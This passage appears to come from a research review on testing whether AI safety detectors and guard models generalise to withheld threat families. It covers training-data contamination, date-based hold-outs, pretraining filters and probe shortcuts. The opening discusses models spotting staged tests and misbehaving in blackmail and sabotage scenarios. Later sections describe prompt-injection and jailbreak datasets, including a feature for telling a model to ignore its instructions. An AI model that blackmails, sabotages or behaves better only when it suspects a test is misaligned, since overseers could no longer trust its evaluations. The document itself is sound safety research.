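Withholding a scenario type from training doesn't remove the problem of models recognising tests. Staged blackmail and sabotage scenarios may both include an implausibly convenient opportunity, or an email that reveals exactly the right secret. A model that learns to spot such signs in one type of scenario can use them in another, much as a web-attack detector can rely on an encoding quirk shared by several attack families. OpenAI's researchers say their experiment did not control for evaluation awareness. They suggest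 that training on documents about AI alignment might make models better at recognising tests without making them better behaved.

Staged tests may also overstate how often a model would misbehave in real use. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude Sonnet 4 treated some scenarios as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as it expected a fictional AI to act. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

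More realistic test items reduce both errors. For one of its evaluations, OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and had the model write a new final reply. Another model then checked the first model's reasoning for signs of deception. These conversations give the model fewer clues that it is being tested, but they cover only situations that users have already brought to it. For rarer dangers, testers still have to invent the scenario. They can write the same temptation in several styles, from obviously staged to mundane, and compare the results. If the model behaves well on the withheld harm category in the staged versions but not in the mundane ones, it was probably responding to the staging.

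## Has a pretrained model really not seen the held-out family?

Most safety systems start from a model pretrained on public text, which probably covers every named threat. If a tester removes path traversal from the fine-tuning data, pretraining may still have included manuals, bug reports and code about it. The test then measures how fine-tuning on other families affects the model's handling of path traversal, which is worth knowing, but it doesn't measure how the model handles a threat that was absent from all its training data.

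The web-attack study by Kisielewicz and colleagues includes a case that separates the two. They used Laya, the model that answers typed questions with a probability, both as its makers released it and after fine-tuning on six attack families. Unmodified, Laya gave no path traversal attack a probability below 0.05. Fine-tuned without path traversal, it gave 76% of them such a probability. Pretraining was the same in both cases, so the fine-tuning must have produced the false confidence. (The unmodified model was still a poor detector. It flagged at most 23% of any family within the 5% review budget.)

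### What the hold-out withheld from Jev and Clef

The zero-shot models Jev and Clef flagged at least 97.6% of every family, and withholding one changed none of their decisions under the review budget. To see why, let $s(x)$ be the model's score for request $x$, $B$ the benign calibration requests, $b$ the budget and $g_{-i}$ the calibration curve fitted without family $i$. The operator flags a request if its calibrated score falls within the top share $b$ of benign ones. Because the curve always rises, it keeps requests in order, and so

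$$g_{-i}(s(x)) > Q_{1-b}\big(\{g_{-i}(s(z)) : z \in B\}\big) \iff s(x) > Q_{1-b}\big(\{s(z) : z \in B\}\big)$$

Nothing on the right-hand side depends on attack data.

The hold-out did affect the probabilities, because the curve depends on known attacks. Average calibration error grew by only 0.019 for Jev and 0.026 for Clef on withheld families, so an operator without examples of a family could still roughly trust the probabilities. But we can't infer much from this about how either model would handle a threat missing from its pretraining, since both may have trained on these public payloads.

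Two indirect checks suggest that the models did more than recall strings. Rewriting the payloads in an equivalent encoding lowered the share flagged by at most five points. The share was also at most five points lower for recent exploits in classes outside the seven families than for recent exploits in general. Both results are consistent with a model that has learned what attacks look like in general, but also with one whose pretraining data covered all these classes extensively. No test on public families can rule out the second explanation.

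### Searching the training data

A tester with access to the training data can search it for the withheld family, usually by looking for shared strings. According to *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), OpenAI treated 13 matching words in a row as contamination for GPT-3 and 50 matching characters for GPT-4. String matching is fast, but it misses examples that have been lightly reworded.

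Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much such searches miss. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish that data, for "semantic duplicates". These are training items that pose the same problem as a test item in different words, so that learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item. They embedded all of the later training data and a 1% sample of the pretraining data, took the closest matches to each test item, and had a language model judge which were duplicates.

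Every problem in MBPP, a set of programming exercises, had at least one duplicate in the pretraining data, as did 76% of the competition problems in CodeForces. No single standard method removed more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs, and all of them combined removed 11% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP. The true number of duplicates is probably higher, because the judge missed some and the search covered only 1% of the pretraining data.

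A few reworded test items in the training data can raise a model's score even on test items that were not copied. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples that included four reworded copies of each item in one half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. On the other half, these models scored 10 to 11 points higher in accuracy than models trained without the copies, though for Olmo 3 part of this difference arose because the model trained without the copies got worse. Scores on a related benchmark mostly did not rise, and in a separate experiment, training on texts that were only similar to the test items helped little or not at all. If the same holds for threat families, a few paraphrased attacks could raise the score on a whole family without improving the model on other families. Nobody has shown this for threats, as the experiments covered only reasoning and programming.

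The search also has to cover passages within documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that models can learn a capability from short passages in otherwise harmless text. A filter that judges whole documents may never examine such passages closely. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which pretrained models on filtered data, about 92% of the pretraining documents passed without further review because they contained at most two blocklisted terms.

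Outsiders cannot search the training data of Jev and Clef. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) describes alternatives, such as checking whether a model can complete a test item from memory or assigns unusually high probability to its wording. These checks mostly detect verbatim exposure. A model trained on reworded attacks would not complete the originals, so a negative result doesn't show that the family was absent from the training data.

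### Hazards dated after the model's release

If a vulnerability became public only after a model's release, its exploit was probably not in the training data, so dates can be used without access to that data. Kisielewicz and colleagues took a public scanning tool's exploits for vulnerabilities that the US database published after 15 September 2026, the day of Jev's release. Nine exploits passed their filters, and five of those were for vulnerabilities published after Clef's release on 1 October.

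Jev flagged all nine and Clef flagged four of its five. With so few cases, the 95% lower bound on the true rate is only 66% for Jev and about 28% for Clef. Jev would have to flag 72 exploits in a row for its lower bound to reach 95%.

The nine also belonged to familiar attack classes, and older knowledge was enough to catch many of them. ModernBERT models each trained on six of the seven old families flagged about six of the nine on average, and the hand-written rule set also flagged about six. Jev's perfect score is therefore almost no evidence of how well it would detect a new kind of attack.

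The same study includes a larger test by date, using an older language model. Qwen2.5-7B came out in September 2024, before any of the study's 423 exploits from 2025 and 2026. It flagged 82% of them, compared with 82% to 96% of each of the seven old families, which it could have read about. So being new did not by itself make an exploit much harder for the model to flag. The kind of attack mattered far more. The model flagged 57% of the exploits in classes outside the seven families, and only 31% of the authentication bypasses, which often look like ordinary use of an application. Those classes are not new either, so the gap reflects how difficult they are and perhaps how much the model had read about each.

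A decline in detection over time does not by itself show that a model had memorised the earlier exploits. Within attack classes, ModernBERT's detection rate fell by 8.3 percentage points for each later year of publication. Its base model was released before the first of these exploits, so memorisation cannot explain the decline, and the exploits themselves must have changed. The same change would affect any model, so a drop after its training cutoff could easily be mistaken for an effect of memorisation.

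Dates can show that a model has not seen an exploit only if the model version is also fixed. TypeSafe, which makes Jev, had changed its default to a newer version by 27 October, and the researchers avoided the problem only because they had requested a numbered version throughout. Cloudflare gives no version number for Clef, which may have changed after its release. Even a test with reliable dates will not stay valid for later models, because once an exploit is public it can enter their training data.

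### Models older than the hazard

A tester can also take a famous hazard and find a model that predates its discovery. Kisielewicz and colleagues tried this for Log4Shell, disclosed in December 2021, using T0, a language model trained before then. They first required T0 to reach an AUROC of 0.80 on their development data for cross-site scripting and SQL injection, both already well known when T0 was trained. It scored 0.19 and 0.23, so it usually rated harmless requests as more suspicious than attacks.

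The researchers were right to stop there, because a model that cannot recognise attacks from its own time would have missed Log4Shell whether or not the attack was new. The rule set from June 2021 was a better choice for a replay because it already worked well on known attacks.

Researchers in economics and history now build models with strict date cutoffs, which might work here. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on models trained on old Polish texts, lists several families of such models. TiMaGPT consists of twelve models with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022, and ChronoGPT has a checkpoint for every year from 1999 to 2024. One checkpoint with a cutoff before December 2021 and one with a cutoff after it would make a natural pair for testing Log4Shell. But the TiMaGPT models are only as large as the smallest GPT-2, so they might well fail the same condition as T0.

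Choosing a cutoff date is not enough to keep later knowledge out of a model. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) explains that the cutoff must apply both to pretraining and to the later stage in which a model learns to follow instructions. Dates can also be wrong. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) traced one leak to catalogue records that date a journal by its first issue, so later volumes of long-running journals could get into the training data. The same could happen with web pages if someone adds a security warning to an old page that keeps its original date.

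An old model may also fail because the test is written in unfamiliar language. In the same paper, rewriting benchmark questions to change their period style lowered the score of a modern model, Qwen3-4B, from about 66 to 54. A model from before Log4Shell might likewise do worse on questions that use the names of newer software. A matched control helps to show how much a training cutoff lowers a model's score. Talkie, a model trained on English text from before 1931, has such a control. The *talkie 13b* page from talkie-lm lists a modern twin with the same architecture and amount of training computation.

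The makers gave such pairs of models Python programming problems, with a few solved examples in the prompt. *Introducing talkie* shows a vintage model correctly writing a function to decode a simple cipher, although programming languages did not exist when its training text was written. The prompt included the encoding function, and the model had to reverse one step. The model succeeded at something absent from its training, but it could learn a good deal about the task from the examples in the prompt. A twin trained on the modern web also differs from talkie in about nine decades of other knowledge, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of a single hazard, and two checkpoints a year apart would be better for that.

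### Facts a model can work out for itself

Even if no training document mentions a hazard, a model may be able to infer it from other documents. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested this with harmless facts in *Connecting the Dots*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements giving the distance from a city known only by a number, such as "City 50337", to other cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. No single statement identified City 50337, but together they showed that it was Paris.

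The researchers then asked the models for the city's name, with no distances in the prompt and no chance to reason in writing. Across five hidden cities and ten fine-tuned models, the answer was right 56% of the time. The models could also use what they had inferred, for example to pick out a typical local food. Treutlein and colleagues point out that removing a dangerous fact from training data may likewise fail to keep a model from learning it, because ordinary laboratory protocols could still imply it.

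Their setup made the task easier than it would be with a real hazard. Each hidden city had about 5,000 statements devoted to it, whereas clues about a real hazard would be scattered among unrelated documents. Results also varied a lot between runs and prompts, and the researchers thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to make such inferences where safety was at stake.

Later work suggests that models still have difficulty joining separate facts from memory. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models on questions that required chaining facts they knew individually, without writing out their reasoning. The models answered 37% to 64% of questions with two links and at most 12% of those with four or more. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) found, in experiments on an artificial corpus, that a standard model answered almost no two-link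 questions when the linking item had never appeared in a two-link training example. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews evidence that a model often retrieves the linking fact but then fails to use it.

Two things weaken this reassurance. When *ImplicitHop* put the facts in the prompt, the same models answered at least 94% of questions with up to three links, so a model with access to documents may infer much more than one working from memory. Chaining a few facts is also a different skill from pooling thousands of clues, as the models did with the distances, so poor results on the first do not rule out the second.

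Models can also turn a description into behaviour. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model trained on the statement that a fictional chatbot speaks German answered in German when prompted as that chatbot. A guard model might similarly learn to flag an attack from an article about it, without training on any examples. Removing a family from the training data therefore means removing descriptions of it too.

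A held-out test can still be valid if the model infers the hazard from related material, because a model facing a new hazard can do the same. Manuals for Log4j, for example, existed before anyone found the flaw. But once a hazard becomes known, people write patches, configuration advice and reports of follow-on flaws, some of which never name it. A model trained on these has clues that nobody could have had before the discovery. Searching the training data for the hazard's name misses many of these clues, but a reliable cutoff date before the discovery excludes them.

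"Unseen" can thus mean at least four things, and a test report should state which of them applies.

| The family is absent from | Example | What may still have taught the model | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | ModernBERT without path traversal | Text about the family in pretraining | Fitting to other families left the model able to handle this one |
| Calibration | Jev and Clef in every fold | Everything in the provider's own training data | The probabilities hold for a family of which the operator has no examples |
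| Pretraining, as well as later training | A model pretrained on filtered data | Missed paraphrases, short passages and clues written in hindsight | The model can manage without direct material on the family |
| The world at training time | Exploits published after Jev's release | Older hazards of the same class | The model copes with new cases of known classes, or with a new class if the hazard belongs to one |

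## What changes when a family is withheld from pretraining?

The strictest way to hold out a threat family is to remove it from the pretraining data. A developer pretrains two models with the same architecture, settings and amount of training, one on the full data and one on the same data without the family. If the models differ on that family and nowhere else, the missing data is the likely cause. Outsiders cannot make this comparison with a commercial model because they have neither its training data nor a version trained without the family.

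The comparison works best with a second set of test items, $R$, from material that both models trained on. With $f_{+i}$ for the model trained on everything and $f_{-i}$ for its filtered twin, the effect of withholding family $i$ is

$$E_i = \big[M(f_{+i}, F_i) - M(f_{-i}, F_i)\big] - \big[M(f_{+i}, R) - M(f_{-i}, R)\big]$$

The first bracket is the held-out gap. The second is close to zero if the models are equally good in general. If one run happened to go better than the other, both brackets grow and much of that chance difference cancels out.

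The drawback is that pretraining is expensive. *Deep Ignorance*, which describes such pairs of language models, puts one training run for a 6.9-billion-parameter model at about 15,600 GPU-hours, or five days on 128 high-end chips. Its pretraining runs were done under a $476,000 contract. A leave-one-family-out test with seven families and three seeds would need (7 + 1) × 3 = 24 such models, or about 375,000 GPU-hours. Researchers have therefore withheld one broad area at a time and mostly trained each model once.

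### Protein models without viruses

Maiwald and colleagues ran the experiment on ESM-2, a design for models that learn from protein sequences much as language models learn from text. Developers of biological models already leave viral data out as a safeguard. Evo 2, a genome model, was trained without the viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes, but there is no matching model trained with those viruses to show what the omission changed.

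The researchers built four filtered versions of a collection of about 49.5 million proteins. Each version after the first removes everything the previous one removed, plus more proteins.

| Withheld from pretraining | Proteins removed | Share of the collection |
|---|---|---|
| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
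| All viruses and their close non-viral relatives | 2,363,337 | 4.8% |

The researchers trained 23 models in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained the four smaller sizes on the full collection and on every filtered version, but the largest only on the full collection and the two versions with the widest exclusions.

Two of their measures matter most here. The first is language modelling. The tester hides one amino acid in a protein, and the model assigns a probability to each candidate for the gap. For a protein $x$ with $n$ positions, the cross-entropy is

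$$c(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p\big(x_i \mid x^{(i)}\big)$$

where $x^{(i)}$ is the protein with position $i$ hidden. Lower is better. The unit is the nat, and a model that guessed evenly among the 20 standard amino acids would score about 3.0.

The second measure is mutation-effect prediction. Laboratories have made thousands of altered versions of certain proteins and recorded how well each one works. The model scores a change from amino acid $a$ to $b$ by how much more probable it finds the new one:

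$$s(a \to b) = \log p\big(x_i = b \mid x^{(i)}\big) - \log p\big(x_i = a \mid x^{(i)}\big)$$

The researchers then used Spearman's rank correlation to compare each model's ranking of the mutations with the laboratory ranking. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The models did not train on laboratory results for this test, so a good ranking had to come from pretraining.

The next table compares models that trained without any viral proteins with unfiltered models of the same size.

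| Parameters | Rise in cross-entropy on viral proteins (nats) | Change in rank correlation on viral mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 |

On non-viral proteins, cross-entropy changed by no more than 0.008 nats at any size. A rise of 0.173 nats means that the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the correct amino acid fell by about 16%. A rise of 0.008 nats would lower it by less than 1%, so the damage was confined to the withheld area.

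Testing on small models saves money but can miss the effect of withholding a family, as the top rows of the table show. At 8 or 35 million parameters, withholding every virus made no detectable difference to mutation prediction, because the small models predicted viral mutations poorly even when trained on viruses. The gap also widened during training, so the effect would probably have been larger if Maiwald and colleagues had trained for 500,000 steps, as in the original ESM-2 runs, instead of 150,000.

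### What scale did for the filtered models

The gap on viral mutations widened because the filtered models improved more slowly as they grew. Between the smallest and largest size, the unfiltered models gained 0.196 in rank correlation and the filtered models gained 0.071, which is 36% as much. On non-viral mutations, the filtered models gained 99% as much as the unfiltered ones.

So a larger model did learn something about viruses from non-viral proteins, but this made up for only part of the missing data. The 36% figure is rough, with a 95% interval from 13% to 60%. A bigger model may perform better on a withheld family than a smaller one does, but still fall further short of how well it could have performed with examples from that family.

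How much carries over also seems to depend on the task. At the two largest sizes, filtering hurt predictions of viral fitness (how well the altered protein does its job) more than predictions of stability (whether it holds its shape). This could be because stability follows rules that all proteins share, but the two groups of experiments cover different proteins, and one group may be harder to predict.

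### A few families account for most of the loss

Few virus families had a drop close to the average of 0.124. Among families with at least 20 test proteins, Retroviridae, which includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the total rise in cross-entropy at 3 billion parameters. Picornaviridae was next, at 6.6%.

The drop in mutation prediction varied nearly as much between families. Rank correlation fell by 0.342 on Retroviridae, by 0.018 on Orthomyxoviridae (which includes influenza) and by 0.010 on Siphoviridae, a group of viruses that infect bacteria. It fell by 0.294 on Flaviviridae, but that estimate comes from only three experiments and its interval includes zero. Six of the 31 viral experiments were on Retroviridae, and they accounted for more than half of the total drop. Without them, the average drop would have been about 0.07.

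The models may never have learned much about influenza, so we can't conclude that they generalised well to it. The viral families that the unfiltered model predicted best tended to lose the most under the widest filter (a correlation of about 0.5 in magnitude). The unfiltered model was far better at Retroviridae than at any other family.

The nested exclusions also show how much a model learns about a family from its relatives. At 3 billion parameters, removing all viruses raised cross-entropy on viral proteins by 0.173 nats, and removing their close non-viral relatives too raised it by a further 0.086. About a third of the total increase appeared only when the relatives were also removed. Some of these relatives may be viral in origin, since retroviruses insert their genes into the DNA of their hosts. A tester who removed only the proteins labelled as viral would have left these relatives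 in the training data, where they would still help the model predict viral proteins.

Training on one viral family helped less with others. In models of 650 million parameters, withholding the families that infect humans had little effect on the families that stayed in training. The ones that got worse mostly had few test proteins, so their estimates are noisy. This agrees with Wei and colleagues' finding that learning carries over much better between species of a genus than between genera. The studies of attack detectors left open whether training on more families prepares a model for a missing one. For these protein models, it seems to help when the extra families are close relatives, and not much otherwise.

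Each of the 23 models comes from a single training run. The reported significance tests cover variation between proteins, not between runs, so they cannot rule out an effect of the random seed. I would not expect chance to produce a gap that grows at each of the five sizes, but it could easily distort the result for one small family.

### Language models without hazardous biology

For *Deep Ignorance*, researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford did the same with text. They pretrained language models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, some with and some without documents on biology that could be used for both medicine and weapons. Their filter first checked documents against a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms that a language model had extracted from scientific papers on the subject. One version of the filter removed every document that contained enough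 of these terms. Another did the same during the main stage of pretraining, but in the final stage it sent the flagged documents to a classifier and kept those the classifier judged harmless.

The researchers tested the models on a public set of questions about this kind of biology, chosen by experts as a harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge. Before testing, they removed the 32% of questions that three other language models could answer correctly from the answer options alone. They also ran a completion version, in which the model never saw the options side by side and the researchers compared the probability it assigned to each answer. Guessing scores 25% on both versions.

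| Training data | Multiple choice (%) | Completion (%) | Average of four general tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Blocklist only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Blocklist, with a classifier in the final stage | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |

The filtered models scored about the same as guessing on the completion test but well above it on multiple choice, perhaps because they had learned general tricks for such questions. A tester who used only one would have reported either complete ignorance or a partial loss, depending on the format. To check whether the filtered models merely lacked practice with multiple choice, the researchers gave extra practice to a filtered and an unfiltered model. Both scores rose by about two points, so the gap remained.

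The general scores suggest how much single runs vary. On one of the four tests, which asks for the last word of a passage, the second filtered model beat the unfiltered one by seven points, and removing biology papers is unlikely to have caused that. The loss on the withheld area is better supported, because the paper gives scores for four filtered models, and all four scored below the unfiltered model by at least six points on multiple choice and at least nine on completion.

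The cause of the loss is less clear than with the proteins, where Maiwald and colleagues could remove viruses by their place in a taxonomy. The blocklist removed more than 8% of all documents, and in one check fewer than half of the documents it flagged covered the targeted material. The filtered models therefore also missed a good deal of ordinary biology, which may explain some of the loss.

The missing knowledge also mattered much less once the prompt supplied it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt, and both filtered and unfiltered models did well. Filtering had removed facts, but not the ability to read a passage and use it, so a low score without documents is little evidence of how the same model would do with a search tool. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that developers add after pretraining to disrupt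 a model's processing of harmful material, did impair this ability. Further training can also restore a withheld ability, so a result from a filtered model applies only to that model as tested.

### A model that knows less may also notice less

So far the aim has been a low score on the withheld area. But removing all material on a hazard may also weaken a model's ability to recognise dangerous requests about it, which the model needs in order to decline them.

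Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, studied the conflict with toxic language as the test case. They used OLMo 1B, a small language model whose developers had filtered toxic text from its training data. They repeated the last 4 billion tokens of its pretraining with about 5% of the text replaced by Reddit posts that had failed the filter. They measured recognition by training a simple classifier on the model's internal representations to separate toxic comments from civil ones, and measured output by scoring the toxicity of each model's continuations of 2,000 prompts.

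The original model, without the Reddit posts, wrote the least toxic text and was the worst at recognising toxicity. Ordinary training on all the posts improved recognition but made the output much more toxic. Adding only the harmless Reddit sentences did not improve recognition, so the improvement came from the toxic material rather than familiarity with the site.

The researchers then tried a method they call SLUNG, which separates reading from writing. In its simplest form, toxic words stay in the text, but the model earns nothing for predicting them. With $l_i = 1$ for a toxic token and 0 for any other, training minimises

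$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i\,:\,l_i = 0} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

If a post contains an insult followed by a calm reply, the model learns to predict the reply with the insult available as context, but it does not learn to produce the insult. Models trained this way recognised toxicity better than models trained normally on the same posts, and their output was far less toxic. Recognition kept improving as the researchers added more toxic text.

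This is good evidence that exposure helps recognition, but it comes from the last stage of one small model's training, not from a pair of models trained from scratch. The original model's training data probably also included some toxic text that its developers' filter missed. Even if a classifier can detect toxicity from a model's internals, the model might not act on that information.

SLUNG is also a poor fit for dangerous knowledge. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues trained models on facts about invented authors while masking their names. The models gave a name in 4% of answers, compared with 34% after ordinary training, but still answered 21% of questions fully correctly, compared with 28%. That might be a good tradeoff for copyrighted names. With hazardous biology, however, the developer wants to withhold the facts themselves, and a model can learn them from whatever text remains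 unmasked.

### Why the conflict is sharper for toxicity than for science

Two groups, led by Maini and by Li, reported in 2025 that filtering toxic or harmful text from pretraining data could make safety-trained models easier to manipulate in some ways. They suspected that a model sometimes has to understand bad behaviour to avoid it. *Deep Ignorance* proposes a limit to that idea. Rudeness, or a willingness to go along with harmful requests, takes no special knowledge, so a model can pick it up from almost anywhere. Precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, and removing those documents can work. This is a reasonable reading of the results, but the paper presents it as speculation, and its filtered models were not trained to refuse requests.

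*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* provides some direct evidence, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Models pretrained on filtered data could still tell medical text from other text. After training to refuse medical questions, models pretrained with only the medical tokens removed applied the refusal to new questions at least as well as unfiltered models did, but models pretrained with whole documents removed applied it poorly. How a developer withholds a family can therefore determine whether the model still recognises it.

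According to the paper, refusing medical questions only requires a model to separate familiar material from unfamiliar material. Toxicity is harder because the same words occur in both toxic and harmless text, so the model has to judge how someone is using them. The filtered models had a similar difficulty within the withheld subject, where they struggled to distinguish one branch of medicine from another, such as neurology from infectious disease. Such a model might refuse every question about viruses, including a patient's question about a vaccine, because it cannot tell which ones are dangerous.

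Testers can check for this by testing both models of a pair on what they know about the withheld family and on how well they separate harmful requests from benign ones on the same subject. The developer wants the two models' scores to differ widely on the knowledge test but only slightly on the other. If both differences are large, a separate guard model can identify the harmful requests. Training the guard model on the withheld material carries less risk because it only returns a verdict rather than writing answers. *Deep Ignorance* divided the work in a similar way, using a classifier trained on more than 15,000 hazardous papers to keep such papers away from the language model.

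## Does a good score show that the model recognised the threat?

A detector can catch most of a withheld family without using the part of each attack that makes it dangerous. In the web-attack study by Kisielewicz and colleagues, the crude n-gram model caught most withheld cross-site scripting through an encoding quirk it had learned from other families. A held-out test alone cannot reveal this kind of shortcut, because the shortcut works on both known and withheld attacks.

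### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

For *When Benchmarks Lie*, Max Fomin pooled 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in emails, web pages or other material that an AI agent reads. The detectors were probes, which are simple classifiers that take as input a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading a prompt. The main probe used activations from the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

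In ordinary cross-validation, where each random fifth of the prompts serves once as the test set, the probe's AUROC was 0.996. When Fomin withheld each dataset in turn instead, it fell to 0.912. The share of harmful-benign pairs that the probe ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Probes on three other language models scored at least 0.998 in cross-validation and between 0.829 and 0.920 with datasets withheld. The cross-validation scores were nearly perfect for all four probes and did not indicate which would do best on withheld datasets.

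The loss ranged from 1 to 25 points across the six datasets that came with official test sets. For these, Fomin could compare accuracy on fresh items from a known dataset with accuracy on the same dataset when it was withheld. Results also depended on the language model. One probe caught 98.9% of a withheld set of injections aimed at tool-using agents, while another, built on a smaller model, caught none.

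Eleven of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a probe can get the label right just by identifying the dataset. A separate classifier identified which dataset an item came from with 96.6% accuracy using processed activations and 89.1% using raw ones, compared with 5.6% for guessing. But one-sided datasets don't fully explain the fall in accuracy, because it also fell by an average of 12.5 points across five datasets that mix malicious and benign prompts.

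### Which features keep their weight

To look for individual shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, few of them active at once. People can often describe what such a feature responds to, for example role-play. A probe trained on these features gives each one a weight. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ when the probe trains on everything, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight when dataset $i$ is left out, the feature's retention is

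$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

The minimum picks out the dataset whose removal hurts the feature most. Here is an invented example with three datasets.

| Invented feature | Weight with all data | Without A | Without B | Without C | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the model to ignore its instructions | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Has the layout of an email | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.1 |

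Nearly all of the email feature's weight comes from dataset B, which may contain only malicious emails. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By that rule, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts for Llama and 22 of 50 for Gemma-3-27B. The Llama count depends a good deal on the cut-off, rising from 7 at 0.3 to 28 at 0.7. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active much more often on malicious prompts than on benign ones, so a tester who checked only that difference would have mistaken them for good attack features.

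However, a feature with low retention is not necessarily a shortcut. Nearly all the password-extraction attempts came from one dataset, Mosscap. A feature that correctly recognises these attempts could lose most of its weight when Mosscap is removed, because the remaining training data would contain few of them. Six of the features labelled as shortcuts traced back to Mosscap, and some of them may in fact recognise password extraction. A feature with high retention may still be a shortcut, because a feature that relies on a quirk shared by every dataset keeps its weight whichever dataset is left out.

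The shortcuts also don't explain the drop in AUROC. Removing all 14 changed it by only 0.1 points, since other features made up for them. Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. A second experiment removed the 16 directions in the activations that best distinguished the datasets. Accuracy on withheld datasets fell by 1.75 points, while removing random directions barely changed it. Some of the same directions seem to identify both the source and the attack, which would explain why seven standard remedies failed to close the gap. The best gained 0.7 points.

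### Withholding a dataset or a category

An appendix to *When Benchmarks Lie* compares withholding one dataset with withholding every dataset in a category. The table gives the Llama probe's accuracy in each case.

| Category | One dataset withheld (%) | Whole category withheld (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests (2 datasets) | 71.1 | 44.6 |
| Jailbreaks (2) | 70.8 | 69.8 |
| Indirect prompt injections (3) | 62.3 | 61.6 |
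| Benign prompts (5) | 94.2 | 90.5 |

Withholding one dataset removes its formatting from training but leaves in the same kind of attack from other sources. The two sets of harmful requests have similar activations, so training on one had helped the probe on the other, and accuracy fell sharply when both were withheld. Accuracy dropped only slightly for jailbreaks, but the probe had probably still trained on some, because two of the mixed datasets outside that category also contain them. Related data can also lower accuracy, which rose by 9.9 points on one set of injections when the other two were withheld as well.

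Many tests of threat families instead withhold one kind of attack and keep the rest of each collection in training. TaskTracker, an earlier injection detector, was tested this way, and so was LEG, the guard model whose developers withheld four topics from a single collection. Other attacks with the same source and formatting as the withheld ones remain in training, so the model can score well by recognising those features rather than the threat. Withholding a whole dataset can also produce a misleadingly high score, because similar attacks remain in the other datasets. A tester with several sources should withhold the family from all of them, then repeat the test with one whole source removed as well.

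*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) also found a drop across datasets, using a larger collection of 29 datasets and five probe designs. AUROC fell from 0.998 in cross-validation to between 0.81 and 0.92 when datasets were withheld. Fomin worked on both studies and both used the same layer of Llama, so this is not independent confirmation.

*Geometry-Lite*, from a separate group (Sim and Park, 2026), withheld seven safety benchmarks in turn and found that an ordinary test can also favour the wrong probe design. On the ordinary test, probes that fitted a boundary between safe and unsafe prompts scored an AUROC of 0.954, against 0.911 for probes based on the average of each class. On the hardest withheld benchmarks, however, the class-average probes separated safe from unsafe prompts more reliably.

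### A classifier that cannot see the attack

One way to find a shortcut is to hide the dangerous part of the input and see whether a classifier still succeeds. Kisielewicz and colleagues did this with web requests, giving a control classifier each request's method, content type, host, path and parameter names but not the values, which contain the attack payloads. This showed that the benchmark's shared request template revealed which requests were attacks.

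The control's AUROC fell from 1.000 to 0.496 after the researchers moved the payloads into the parameters of real browsing requests, ignoring what each parameter meant. They also removed harmless requests that had no parameters, because every attack was now in a parameter and a request without one could have been identified as safe for that reason alone.

This rules out only the cues available to the control, and the encoding quirk was not one of them because it was inside the values. A tester therefore needs a different check for cues that appear alongside the harmful content.

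The same control also shows how much the scanning tool's format helped when the researchers added older exploits to the training data. With this data, ModernBERT flagged 99% of the exploits from 2025 and 2026, and the classifier that was given no values flagged 93%. The tool's requests differ from ordinary browsing in their paths, random tokens and callback addresses.

### Benign twins

The researchers measured how much the detectors relied on this format by making benign twins of 62 exploit requests that had the attack in a parameter value. They replaced that value with a legitimate search term, file name, user name or link to the same site, in the same encoding. The table shows how often each detector flagged the exploits and their twins, at thresholds that allowed about 5% false alarms on browsing traffic.

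| Detector | Exploits flagged (%) | Twins flagged (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, zero-shot | 84 | 2 | 82 |
| ModernBERT, without older exploits | 67 | 1 | 66 |
| Jev, zero-shot | 100 | 37 | 63 |
| n-gram model, with older exploits | 87 | 52 | 35 |
| ModernBERT, with older exploits | 100 | 89 | 11 |
| Classifier without values, with older exploits | 100 | 100 | 0 |

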